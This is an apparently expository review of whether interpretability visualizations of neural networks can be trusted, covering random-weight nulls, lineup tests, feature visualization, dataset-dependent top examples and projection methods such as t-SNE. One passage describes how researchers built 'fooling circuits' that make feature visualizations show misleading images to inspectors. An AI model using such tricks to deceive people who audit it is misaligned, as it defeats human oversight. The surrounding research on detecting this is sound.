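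- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Hierarchical clustering, k-means and Trim's sorting by hand may be an example of this.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** Someone shows that the activations contain the position of the cheese, for instance, and concludes that the network uses it.

Ordinary statistics deal with estimation error, and nulls with much of the mismatch between measurement and claim. The researchers consider non-identifiability the deeper problem, and give a small example. Two units, A and B, both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A diagram that shows only A or only B predicts the output correctly. Discovering that each diagram leaves something out requires intervening on the network, for example by setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which the diagram with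 only B fails to predict. A comparison with random networks wouldn't reveal this, because both diagrams correctly describe the real network's ordinary behaviour.

### A corrected test

The paper's appendix turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network and for B randomized ones. The p-value is

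(1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

If training made no difference, the trained network would be another draw from the same distribution as the B random ones. All B + 1 networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the trained one would do so with probability 1/(B + 1). The p-value can't be smaller than that, however far ahead the trained network is. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

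The researchers tried the test on three probes, each time with 100 randomized networks. For sentiment, they used ordinary pretrained BERT and 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks, though the gap widened in the later layers. The probe's accuracy therefore isn't evidence that BERT represents sentiment, although BERT may well do so in a way this probe misses.

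The second probe's task was to identify parts of speech in 500 sentences. When the researchers compared the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing, the effects shrank considerably, and only those in the middle layers remained significant. They warn against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information, because much of it is already in the input tokens and survives a pass through random layers.

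For the third, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million weights. This time they kept the trained embeddings and randomized the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and by the last random layer this had fallen to about 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the last layer they were about 25 standard deviations ahead of the random ones. So the layers did learn some geography, but a comparison with guessing would also have counted everything the embeddings already contained as something the layers had learned.

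### Which null answers which question?

Fully random weights are the simplest null, but a trained network's picture can differ from a random network's for uninteresting reasons. The paper on dead salmons suggests several alternatives without ranking them. The table puts them in a rough order from weak to strict, because a null is usually harder to beat if it keeps more of the trained network's properties.

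| Null | What it retains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random weights | The architecture and the inputs | Does the picture depend on training at all? |
| Random weights in some blocks of layers | The rest of the trained network | Did these layers learn the pattern, or was it already in what they received? |
| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles between points | Does the pattern belong to individual units, or only to the layer as a whole? |
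| Training on shuffled labels | The architecture, the inputs and a full training run | Does the pattern depend on the real link between inputs and answers? |
| A partly trained checkpoint | Everything the network had learned by then | Did the pattern appear only once the network had learned the behaviour? |

Fully random weights can be chosen in different ways. Heap and colleagues' random networks resembled the trained one more closely when their weights matched the trained weights in size than when they came from the start of training. If a trained network's picture differs only from the picture made with weights from the start of training, the difference might just reflect the trained network's larger weights, so random weights of matched size are the better default.

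Rotation can't test ndisp's groups. The clustering algorithms and the hyperbrush depend only on distances, which rotation preserves, so they would produce the same picture. Rotation would be a good test of a claim about channel 55, because it mixes that channel with the other 127.

Researchers can also shuffle only the labels used to analyse the network, which takes less compute because the network isn't retrained. This tests whether the picture matches the labels better than chance, but not whether training caused the match. The maze network learned from rewards and has no labels, so the nearest equivalent to training on shuffled labels is probably to train a copy with the reward in a random square and the cheese still visible but unrelated to the reward.

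Comparisons with a partly trained checkpoint are the hardest to interpret. A late checkpoint should resemble the finished network, so getting the same picture from both doesn't count against the visualization. The useful comparison is with a checkpoint from before the mouse could find the cheese.

### The lineup protocol

All of these tests need a way to decide whether two pictures are really different, and the author of a tool is badly placed to judge this by eye. Statisticians who work with plots have a procedure for it, the lineup protocol, which Buja and colleagues introduced in 2009. Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read From Data Plots*, describe how it works:

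1. The researcher states a null hypothesis, for example that two variables are unrelated.
2. A computer creates datasets for which the hypothesis is true. It often does this by shuffling one variable, which breaks any link with the other but keeps the values themselves.
3. The computer draws these datasets in exactly the same way as the real one and puts the real plot at a random place among them. A typical lineup has 20 plots, 19 of them null.
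4. A viewer picks the plot that looks most different from the rest.
5. If it is the real one, this counts as evidence against the null hypothesis, because a viewer who saw nothing special in it would pick it only one time in 20.
6. The viewer explains the choice, which tells the researcher what stood out.

Researchers usually remove titles, scales and other context from the plots so that viewers can see the patterns without interference from what they already believe, as Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Colour Blinded by the Noise*. Buja and colleagues also proposed a Rorschach protocol, which shows how much apparent structure randomness can produce. Trim could apply this by colouring a dozen untrained networks before looking at the trained one again.

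There is some evidence that lineups work. In 2013, Majumder and colleagues compared lineups, judged by paid viewers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with conventional tests of the same hypotheses and found that the two performed similarly. Lineups also became better at detecting real effects as the number of viewers increased. The comparison used simple plots for which a conventional test exists, so it only indirectly supports using lineups on coloured mazes.

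For ndisp, a lineup would contain 20 colourings of the same maze, one from the trained network and 19 from copies with random weights. The user has to treat all 20 pictures the same way. If Trim corrects the groups by hand only for the trained network, viewers may pick that picture because he tidied it. He could leave out the corrections, or make them on all 20 without knowing which picture is real. Colours should also follow a fixed rule, and the activations need a common scale so that the real picture doesn't stand out just because it is brighter.

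The question viewers are asked also matters. If they are asked for the most different picture, they might choose the trained network's because it is the messiest of the 20. That would show that training affects the picture, but it would hardly support a claim that training makes it clearer. To test that claim, Trim could ask which picture separates the objects in the maze most cleanly, and choose that question before anyone sees the lineup.

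### Five viewers

If only one viewer is tested and picks the real picture, the p-value is 0.05, which is weak evidence. Suppose five viewers choose independently and each has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real picture by luck. The probability that none of them picks it is 0.95⁵, or 0.774, and the probability that exactly one does is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 0.204. The probability that two or more pick it is therefore about 0.023, so two correct choices out of five are fairly good evidence. One correct choice out of five is little evidence, because at least one viewer will be right by luck 23% of the time.

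This calculation fails if all five viewers see the same panel. Suppose that training makes no difference, but one of the 20 pictures has a bright red patch and everybody picks it. There is a 1 in 20 chance that this is the real picture, so the probability of two or more correct choices is 0.05. If two pictures stand out and each viewer is equally likely to pick either, the real one is among them 10% of the time, and at least two viewers then pick it with a probability of 0.81. The overall probability of two or more correct choices is then 0.08, more than three times the figure for independent viewers.

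Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest giving each viewer a lineup with different null pictures. This helps when one null picture is distracting, but the viewers all still see the same real picture, which might be unusual by chance. In the extreme case where all five viewers have exactly the same taste and each sees 19 new null pictures, two or more would still pick the real picture about 6.5% of the time if training made no difference.

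For the choices to be independent, each viewer would need a separately trained network as well as separate nulls. With only one trained network, it is safer to count the group as a single judge. The viewers vote for one panel, with ties broken at random, and the group has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the real picture by luck, however similar their tastes are. Adding viewers makes the group more likely to notice a real difference, but only adding null pictures can bring the p-value below 0.05.

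### Reading a pass or a failure

If viewers reliably pick out the trained network's picture, the picture depends on training, but the author may still have misread it. Viewers might choose ndisp's picture because of a pattern around the walls while Trim interprets the colour of the cheese, though their explanations may reveal this. Even if they noticed the cheese, the lineup wouldn't show that the network uses it to steer. Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests but came last in Arras and colleagues' comparison.

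A picture that fails this comparison can still be accurate. If an untrained first layer also separates the corners, the trained layer still separates them, but the separation can't be attributed to training. Mason and colleagues point out that noise can produce interesting patterns too, so viewers may see a clear pattern in the real plot and still fail to pick that plot out. The comparison can also fail because the panel was too small or the maze was badly chosen.

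### Are nulls and viewers too hard to find?

Anyone with a network's code can randomize its weights in seconds, whereas neuroscientists can't easily make an otherwise identical brain that has learned nothing. The paper on dead salmons notes that several nulls need no retraining and take no more compute than a single run of the network. Its framework isn't intended for exploratory work, but an explorer can still use the nulls. For ndisp, the main burden would be on Trim's time, since 19 null pictures mean 19 more rounds of grouping and colouring by hand, which is a good reason to test an automatic version first.

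Choosing a null that removes the structure in question and changes little else is harder. A researcher who isn't sure which null is right can use two. If the picture differs from the one produced with fully random weights, but not from the one produced by a network trained with the reward in random squares, it probably shows something the network learns about mazes in general rather than about cheese.

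Viewers don't need to understand neural networks, which makes impartial ones easier to find. Five students from another department would do, if they haven't seen ndisp's pictures before. A specialist might notice a subtle difference that the students miss, though, so their failure to find the real picture is weaker evidence than their success. Trim would be a poor viewer for mazes he has already coloured, but he could try new ones that a colleague has shuffled.

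Some claims can be tested without viewers, such as the claim that eleven of the maze network's channels follow the cheese. An untrained convolutional network also reacts locally to whatever is in the image, so a few of its channels might follow the cheese too. A researcher could define following the cheese with a rule, such as the highest activation moving to the right place in 90% of paired mazes, and count the channels that satisfy it in the trained network and in 19 randomly initialized ones. If the trained network had eleven and no random network had more than six, the p-value would be 1/20. If two random networks had eleven or more, it would be 3/20, and eleven channels would no longer look remarkable.

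## Do synthetic images and top examples show what a unit responds to?

A comparison with untrained networks can show that training changed a unit, but not what the unit responds to. To find that out, researchers usually look at inputs that activate the unit strongly, either synthetic images (feature visualizations) or real inputs (exemplars). Both show only the high end of the unit's activation range, and the unit can behave quite differently on ordinary inputs.

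### Activation maximization

A computer makes a feature visualization by activation maximization. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and nudges all the pixels in the direction that increases it. After hundreds of such steps, it has an image x that roughly maximizes

s(x) − λR(x),

where s(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

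Without the penalty, the result is an image full of noise and meaningless fine patterns that still activates the unit strongly. *Feature Visualization* likens it to an optical illusion for neural networks. With enough steps, some of what the unit detects also appears, but the fine patterns dominate. Nobody fully understands why these patterns form. They seem to form partly because some layers skip or merge positions, which puts a checkerboard pattern into the calculated pixel changes.

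Researchers suppress the noise in several ways. They can penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, but this also discourages real edges. They can shift, rotate or rescale the image a little before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Or they can use a second network trained to model what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic images, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the second.

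A penalty can make an image easier to read but less faithful. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for fine stripes and 6 for broad ones, and the penalty is 8 for fine stripes and 1 for broad ones. With λ, the penalty's weight, set to 0, the computer draws fine stripes. With λ = 1, fine stripes score 10 − 8 = 2 and broad ones score 6 − 1 = 5, so it draws broad stripes, as it does whenever λ is above about 0.57. People will find the second image clearer, but they will probably wrongly conclude that the unit responds most to broad stripes.

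The penalty does less harm if it removes only patterns that never occur in photographs. An essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems, also titled *Feature Visualization*, warns that nobody has proved that the fine patterns never occur there, and that researchers tune these methods until the images make sense to people.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, measured the trade-off between activation and realism. Any image can be broken down into waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes at the average for natural photographs and adjusts only the phases. It also crops the image at random and adds noise during the optimization. On one image classifier, leaving out the cropping and noise raised the average activation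 from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images much less like real photographs.

Higher activation doesn't make an image more faithful, since the extra activation may come from patterns that never appear in the network's inputs in actual use. But Fel and colleagues also concede that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network. If a classifier relies on something it shouldn't, an image may have to look unnatural to reveal it.

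### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations show almost anything. They added what they call a fooling circuit to Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet. For example, to disguise a unit that responds to feathers, they would do the following:

1. Train a small classifier to tell photographs from the synthetic images that appear during activation maximization. Theirs was right 99.49% of the time.
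2. Add a new unit that copies the feather unit whenever this classifier detects a photograph.
3. Make the new unit copy a donut unit whenever the classifier detects a synthetic image.

Geirhos and colleagues built a circuit with a new unit that responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximization draws a donut for it. They did the same to the network's whole last layer, so that activation maximization produced a different unit's picture for each one. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the units' pictures show the Mona Lisa.

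Their second trick, which needs no classifier, relies on synthetic images usually activating a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. They added filters that stay inactive for photographs and switch on only at these extreme activations. With the filters added, all 512 units in one layer of another classifier had nearly identical feature visualizations, and its accuracy didn't change.

These tricks matter most to people, such as regulators, who inspect networks built by someone else. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a fooling circuit, but the second trick relies on a gap that already exists in ordinary networks. If no training image activates a unit as strongly as the synthetic image does, training could not have corrected the network's behavior at that level of activation.

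### Different paths through an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. They made feature visualizations for the units in the last layer, each of which stands for a known class such as "cat". They put these images and ordinary photographs through the network and compared the activations in every layer. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0.

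In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between synthetic images and photographs of the same class was close to 0. In many of these layers, a synthetic image of a cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

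This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the images to explain the steps between input and output. But the conclusion is somewhat broader than the evidence, which comes from one method applied to the output units of one network. Synthetic images also have strange colours and lack normal backgrounds, which could change many activations that have little to do with cats. A narrower test would compare only the units that contribute most to the "cat" output. If even their activations differed, the case against the images would be much stronger.

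The test is harder to run on a unit inside the network, because nobody knows in advance which photographs belong with it. A researcher could use exemplars, but the comparison would then depend on how well they were chosen. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations for exploratory rather than confirmatory work, and always alongside other methods. They add that combining the visualizations with natural examples may not be enough, because someone can manipulate those too.

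### What the impossibility argument leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no feature visualization method can be reliable for every network. They treat a unit as a function f that gives an activation f(x) for each image x. At best, feature visualization finds the images that produce the highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations. They ask whether someone could use this information to predict the activation for a new image.

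Suppose two units both have their highest activation, 1, for a particular picture of stripes and their lowest, 0, for a blank image. For almost all other images, the first unit's activation is near 0 and the second's is near 1. Their feature visualizations are identical, but a photograph of a dog might produce an activation of 0.01 in the first and 0.99 in the second. A prediction based only on the visualizations would be the same for both units, so it would be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them.

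The theorem generalizes this. For any way of turning the two images and their activations into predictions, there is a unit for which the largest error is at least

(highest activation − lowest activation) / 2.

Someone who ignored the images and always guessed the midpoint would never do worse than that. The result holds for neural networks in general, including those trained to minimize error on data. A similar theorem covers the easier task of saying whether a new image's activation will be closer to the top or the bottom of the range. Of the kinds of function Geirhos and colleagues considered, the images guarantee accurate predictions only for very simple ones, such as a straight line with a single input.

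But the theorem proves only that a misleading unit exists, not that training often produces one. It also concerns the largest error over all possible images, most of which look like static and would never reach the network in practice. And it applies only to images at the two extremes of the unit's responses, so it doesn't rule out learning more from examples across the whole range.

A researcher with a particular network can also run it on more images, which the theorem doesn't allow. The synthetic image for the baseball unit suggests that the unit detects stripes. The researcher could collect 100 photographs of striped shirts and 100 of plain ones, and check whether the striped shirts usually activate the unit more. If they do, the synthetic image was a good guide in that respect, even though nothing guaranteed it.

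### Top examples that change with the dataset

Top examples avoid the penalty and the unnatural patterns, but they depend on the dataset they come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated units in the last layer of BERT, the older language model also used in the dead salmon demonstration.

The top examples for unit 221 differed between datasets. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs, which suggests that the unit detects song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia dataset, they were about historical events and began with a date. In a sample from online novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have formed a clear and seemingly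 well-supported idea of what the unit detects.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the set contained top examples or randomly drawn sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for units but in only 14% of the random sets, so they weren't just imagining the patterns in the top examples. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions in activation space. A clear pattern is therefore no evidence that BERT uses that unit for a concept. On average, each unit had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

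Bolukbasi and colleagues think three things combine to produce the illusion:

- **Each dataset covers only a small part of the language.** A simple classifier could usually tell from the activations which dataset a sentence came from. The furthest sentences in any direction will then be different kinds of sentence in different datasets.
- **BERT gives similar sentences similar activations.** The top ten in almost any direction are therefore likely to include close neighbours with a topic in common, even if the direction itself has nothing to do with that topic.
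- **People differ in how readily they see patterns.** One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 in 25.

A few unusual sentences also came up repeatedly. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others accounted for 48% of Quora's top examples, but removing them didn't make the illusion disappear.

Some directions had a more consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each dataset into five equal groups by activation and checked whether words became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In a single dataset, about 27% of the pairs of a unit and a word showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% if the groups were in random order. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets. This is still far more than chance would produce, but most trends found in one dataset didn't appear in all the others.

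The experiment used one model and one way of summarizing a sentence. The researchers checked earlier layers only informally and left images for future work, but images could easily have the same problem. The photographs that suggested a baseball unit also came from a dataset, and a dataset with more striped shirts and fewer baseballs might have suggested a different interpretation.

Some newer feature visualizations are also limited by the examples in the dataset. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until the distribution of its activations resembles that of real reference images, rather than maximizing an activation. For a unit inside the network, the references are the image patches that activate it most. The method also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit, so that the grass behind a bird doesn't appear in the picture for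 a unit that detects beaks. This weighting should remove some irrelevant detail, but it can't make up for examples that the dataset lacks.

### A check with more datasets and the middle of the range

A practical check is to use at least two datasets from different sources and to show examples from the middle of the activation range as well as the top. For the baseball unit, the middle examples should include distant or half-hidden baseballs if it detects baseballs, and striped shirts, fences and zebra crossings if it detects stripes.

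Examples from different datasets should be compared on a common activation scale. In BERT, the activations of the top ten examples from two datasets overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. Comparing examples by rank can therefore pair very strong activations from one dataset with much weaker ones from the other, and the examples may differ for that reason alone. It is better to divide the activation range into the same bands for every dataset, such as 0 to 2 and 2 to 4, and show a few random examples from each band. The display should also give the number of examples in each band, since three sentences are weak evidence of what a unit responds to.

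The images that activate a feature most strongly can hide other things it responds to. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated images at increasing levels of activation for one feature of an image network. The less strongly activating images had green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often without a clear ball. The most strongly activating ones all had a prominent tennis ball, with more varied surroundings. Someone who saw only those would probably call it a ball feature and miss the court. This is one illustrative case, and the image generator could have influenced the details.

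### Tilting the distribution instead of cutting it

Zhou and colleagues propose to replace the single best image, or the few top ones, with a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be how common an image x is among natural images. They give each image a new probability

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z,

where β sets how strongly the activation counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0, q is the same as p. As β grows, images with high activations become more common, but no image suddenly disappears. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one departs least from p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

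For example, suppose 90% of photographs have no stripes and an activation s of 0, 9% have faint stripes and an activation of 1, and 1% have bold stripes and an activation of 3. With β = 1, the formula multiplies each share by exp(s) and divides the results by their sum, 1.345.

| Photographs | Share p | Activation s | p × exp(s) | Tilted share q | Share if only s above 2 counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
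| No stripes | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Faint stripes | 0.09 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Bold stripes | 0.01 | 3 | 0.201 | 0.15 | 1 |

Bold stripes become 15 times as common as in ordinary photographs, but faint ones still appear. The threshold keeps only the bold ones, so a viewer would not learn that the unit also responds to faint stripes.

Zhou and colleagues identify three biases of thresholds. One is that most of the examples above a threshold may only just exceed it. With the same numbers and a threshold of 0.5, nine in ten of the remaining photographs have faint stripes, although the display is supposed to show what activates the unit strongly.

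A small change in a threshold can also change the result a lot. Raising this one from 0.9 to 1.1 reduces the share of faint stripes from 90% to zero, so the unit seems to detect something more specific. Raising β from 1 to 1.1 only changes the three shares to 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19.

A threshold also moves further from natural images than it needs to for the average activation it reaches. The photographs above a threshold of 0.5 have an average activation of 1.2. Tilting reaches the same average with a β of about 1.39, which gives shares of 0.47, 0.19 and 0.34. The threshold lowers the probability of a photograph without stripes by 0.90, and tilting lowers it by 0.43. Zhou and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction in a simulation. At the highest average activation they tried, the thresholded distribution was a distance of 0.62 from the original and the tilted one 0.51,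 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Zhou and colleagues call this an interpretability gap, but staying close to natural images doesn't necessarily make a display easier to understand. In the tilted distribution with an average of 1.2, almost half the photographs have no stripes and don't activate the unit at all. Viewers could be badly confused unless the activation is printed beside each photograph. A large β concentrates the distribution on the extreme. At β = 3, photographs with bold stripes make up 97% of the distribution, so sampling from it is nearly the same as showing only the top examples. It therefore makes sense to show samples for several values of β.

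The account also explains why the single best image can be unrepresentative, even with a perfect penalty. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads. Similarly, the image that maximizes s(x) − λR(x) can be the most probable image under the researcher's assumptions and still look nothing like a typical image that activates the unit.

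### How faithful were the images for DINOv3?

Nobody can list all natural images, so Zhou and colleagues sample from q with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a realistic image step by step. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished image and nudges it towards a higher activation. The samples only approximately follow q, because exact sampling would need a correction that they can't compute.

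The researchers tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a large image network, using 100 randomly chosen features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They measured faithfulness by how strongly the images activate the feature. They tuned each method to reach a similar level, so the averages were close: 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce suitable images. EnergyDPS scored higher than MACO on two automatic measures of image quality. It scored higher than DiffExplainer on one of them and almost the same on the other. Human and AI raters also found its images clearer.

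This is reasonable evidence that the images are more natural and easier to read at a given activation. It can't show that they are more faithful, because the comparison held activation, its only measure of faithfulness, roughly constant. Only DEXTER, another prompt-based method, clearly differed in activation, reaching just 1.4 on a feature where the others reached about 15. DEXTER's image was a poor guide to that feature, but this is little evidence about whether EnergyDPS is more faithful than MACO.

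Activation is also a weak measure of faithfulness. Images of pure noise can have high activations, and so can the Mona Lisa in an altered network. Zhou and colleagues generated images for one feature while also pulling them towards a text prompt about a great white shark. As they made the images match the prompt more closely, the content changed markedly, but the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They see this as a reason not to mix prompts into the method. It also means that images with very different content can score equally well on their measure of faithfulness.

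The diffusion model could influence the content of the images even without a prompt. When Zhou and colleagues replaced theirs with one trained only on faces, one of the image-quality scores fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and they advise interpreting the images relative to the chosen model. Generating images for the same feature with several diffusion models, and keeping only the content the images share, would be a useful next test. Geirhos and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison of activations would also be useful, since it doesn't depend on how strongly the final unit responds.

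The maze network is an easier case because a program generates its mazes, so no diffusion model is needed. A researcher could generate 10,000 mazes, record the highest activation s of channel 55 in each, and sample mazes with probabilities proportional to exp(βs) for several values of β. If a few mazes dominate the sample at a high β, the researcher can generate more mazes or lower β. The choice of p still matters, because if the cheese is always near the top-right corner, as it was in training, the sample can't distinguish a channel that follows the cheese from one that responds to the corner. The researcher should repeat the sampling with mazes in which the cheese can be anywhere.

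## What can a flat map of activations be trusted to show?

Feature visualizations and exemplars usually describe one unit at a time, while a flat map, or projection, shows how a whole layer responds to many inputs. In a layer with 128 channels, each point in activation space has 128 coordinates. A flat map has only two, so it nearly always distorts something, and what it distorts depends on the method.

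### How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP flatten the points

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and uses these two as the axes of the map. Two points are at least as far apart in activation space as they are on the map, because projecting them onto these axes can't increase the distance between them. But points that are close on the map may differ a lot in a direction that the map leaves out. The share of the total variation that the two axes retain should therefore appear next to the map. If it is only 15%, closeness on the map is weak evidence of closeness in activation space.

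t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) tries to keep neighbours together rather than preserve distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, describe how it works:

1. For each point, t-SNE converts the distances to all other points into affinities that add up to 1. The affinity for a point at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). The width σ differs from point to point and depends on a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have.
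2. It calculates affinities between the points on the map in a similar way, but in proportion to 1/(1 + d²).
3. It moves the points on the map in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of affinities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Because σ adapts to each point's surroundings, a tight cluster and a loose one can end up the same size on the map.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the map so that its links match the original ones as closely as possible. *Reviewer #2*, a conference poster, attributes the differences between UMAP and t-SNE mainly to how UMAP arranges the map, not to how it models the original relationships. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as treating similarity as yes-or-no, so that two points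 either are neighbours or aren't. This makes both methods good at showing which points belong together but poor at showing how far apart the rest are.

### Distances, sizes and gaps

t-SNE can badly mislead someone about the distance between clusters. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to about 10.05 and 10.44, and the clusters almost disappear. But this multiplies all of a point's affinities by the same factor, exp(−100/2σ²), which cancels out when t-SNE normalizes them to add up to 1. The normalized affinities don't change, so t-SNE can draw exactly the same map, with two clearly separate clusters.

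Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered dataset has "impostors" like this, which have the same possible t-SNE maps but clusters that can be arbitrarily weakly separated. They also constructed one from real measurements of 2,638 cells. Activations could easily behave this way, because independent noise in many units adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Ignoring such noise can be an advantage of t-SNE, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, but it means a wide gap on the map doesn't imply a wide gap in activation space.

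They also prove that t-SNE can't show how extreme an outlier is. On a map of many points, the gap between one point and the rest can't be much more than 3.3 times the width of the rest, however far away the point really is. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of whom had committed fraud, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users with the others, while PCA mostly kept them apart.

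This seems to conflict with Jeon and colleagues, who consider t-SNE and UMAP better than PCA for finding outliers. Their main evidence is an experiment in which people found outliers best with those two methods. Both findings could be right, because people may easily spot a point between two tight clusters but never notice a very distant point that t-SNE has drawn beside a cluster.

The first two columns of this table summarize Jeon and colleagues' advice, and the third suggests a check that doesn't rely on a map.

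| What the reader wants to know | Better method | Check in activation space |
|---|---|---|
| Which points are neighbours? | t-SNE or UMAP | List each point's nearest neighbours |
| Which clusters exist? | t-SNE or UMAP | Run a clustering algorithm on the original points |
| Which points are outliers? | t-SNE or UMAP (disputed) | Measure each point's distance to its nearest neighbour |
| How far apart are two clusters? | PCA | Calculate the distance between their averages |
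| How well do known classes separate? | PCA | Compare distances within and between classes |
| Which cluster is denser? | PCA | Compare the average distances within the clusters |

Most of these checks take a few lines of code. A map is more useful for choosing which clusters to compare than for comparing them.

### How common is the misuse?

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the field that builds interactive displays for analysing data. They found t-SNE in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. Researchers mostly chose suitable methods for finding neighbours and clusters. They did so much less often for judging distances and densities, because they kept using t-SNE and UMAP for those tasks too. In 44% of the papers, researchers gave no reason for their choice of method. Jeon and colleagues then interviewed 12 researchers who use such maps and eight who study the methods.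 They concluded that the main cause of unsuitable choices is limited knowledge of the methods, and that papers warning about the problem have done little to help.

The review counts mismatches between methods and tasks, not false conclusions, so some researchers who compared clusters on a t-SNE map may still have been right. Jeon and colleagues sometimes had to infer the task from a paper's examples. They judged suitability by method alone because almost none of the papers reported their settings.

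The counts also don't describe science as a whole. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA and similar methods much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. It also found that they often use maps both to explore and to confirm, in ways that could produce spurious interpretations, and choosing PCA doesn't prevent this.

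### The Grand Tour

The Grand Tour shows many flat views of the points in activation space. It slowly rotates the cloud of points and projects it onto the screen, so that a viewer would eventually see it from every side. ndisp's scatter plot also relies on rotating the points. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) recommend the method in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* for comparing layers and training steps, because each view is linear. If the view stays fixed, a point moves on the screen only when its activations change.

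They demonstrated this on a network that learned to read handwritten digits. It learned most digits early, but didn't recognise 1 until its 14th pass through the training data or 7 until its 21st. In a fixed linear view, the points for each of these digits moved to that digit's corner when the network learned to recognise it. On t-SNE and UMAP maps the change was hard to find, because each point's position depends on all the others and the whole map rearranged. These maps still differed markedly between passes 30, 31 and 32, even though the network had begun to settle by then.

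A linear view can also preserve shapes that a t-SNE map loses. Another network sometimes confused sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. In a suitable linear view, most of the points lay along the edges of a triangle, which means the network usually confused only two kinds of shoe at a time. t-SNE drew the three kinds as separate clusters. For pullovers, coats and shirts, the points in the linear view also filled the middle of the triangle, which means the network confused all three.

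PCA is linear too, but Li, Zhao and Scheidegger found it less helpful for the network's final layer. The points there varied about equally in many directions, so each of the first two axes captured little more of the variation than the third.

Layers need to be aligned before they are compared, because a layer can rotate the cloud of points without changing its arrangement. If a layer only reverses the signs of two activations, for example, it turns the cloud by 180 degrees, but a simple animation would show every point passing through the centre. Any linear step in a network amounts to a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. The Grand Tour rotates the points anyway, so Li, Zhao and Scheidegger cancel the network's rotations and show only the stretching and the nonlinear steps. This suits questions about groups of points, but not claims about a single unit, since rotation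 mixes the units.

The method also works less well in wide layers. A random flat view of a space with D dimensions retains, on average, 2/D of a squared distance. If two clusters are equally wide in every direction and ten widths apart, a typical view of a ten-dimensional layer shows them about 10 × √(2/10), or 4.5, widths apart, which is easy to see. With 128 dimensions, they appear only about 10 × √(2/128), or 1.25, widths apart and usually overlap. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger suggest UMAP or t-SNE for finding clusters, since these methods make better use of the two dimensions.

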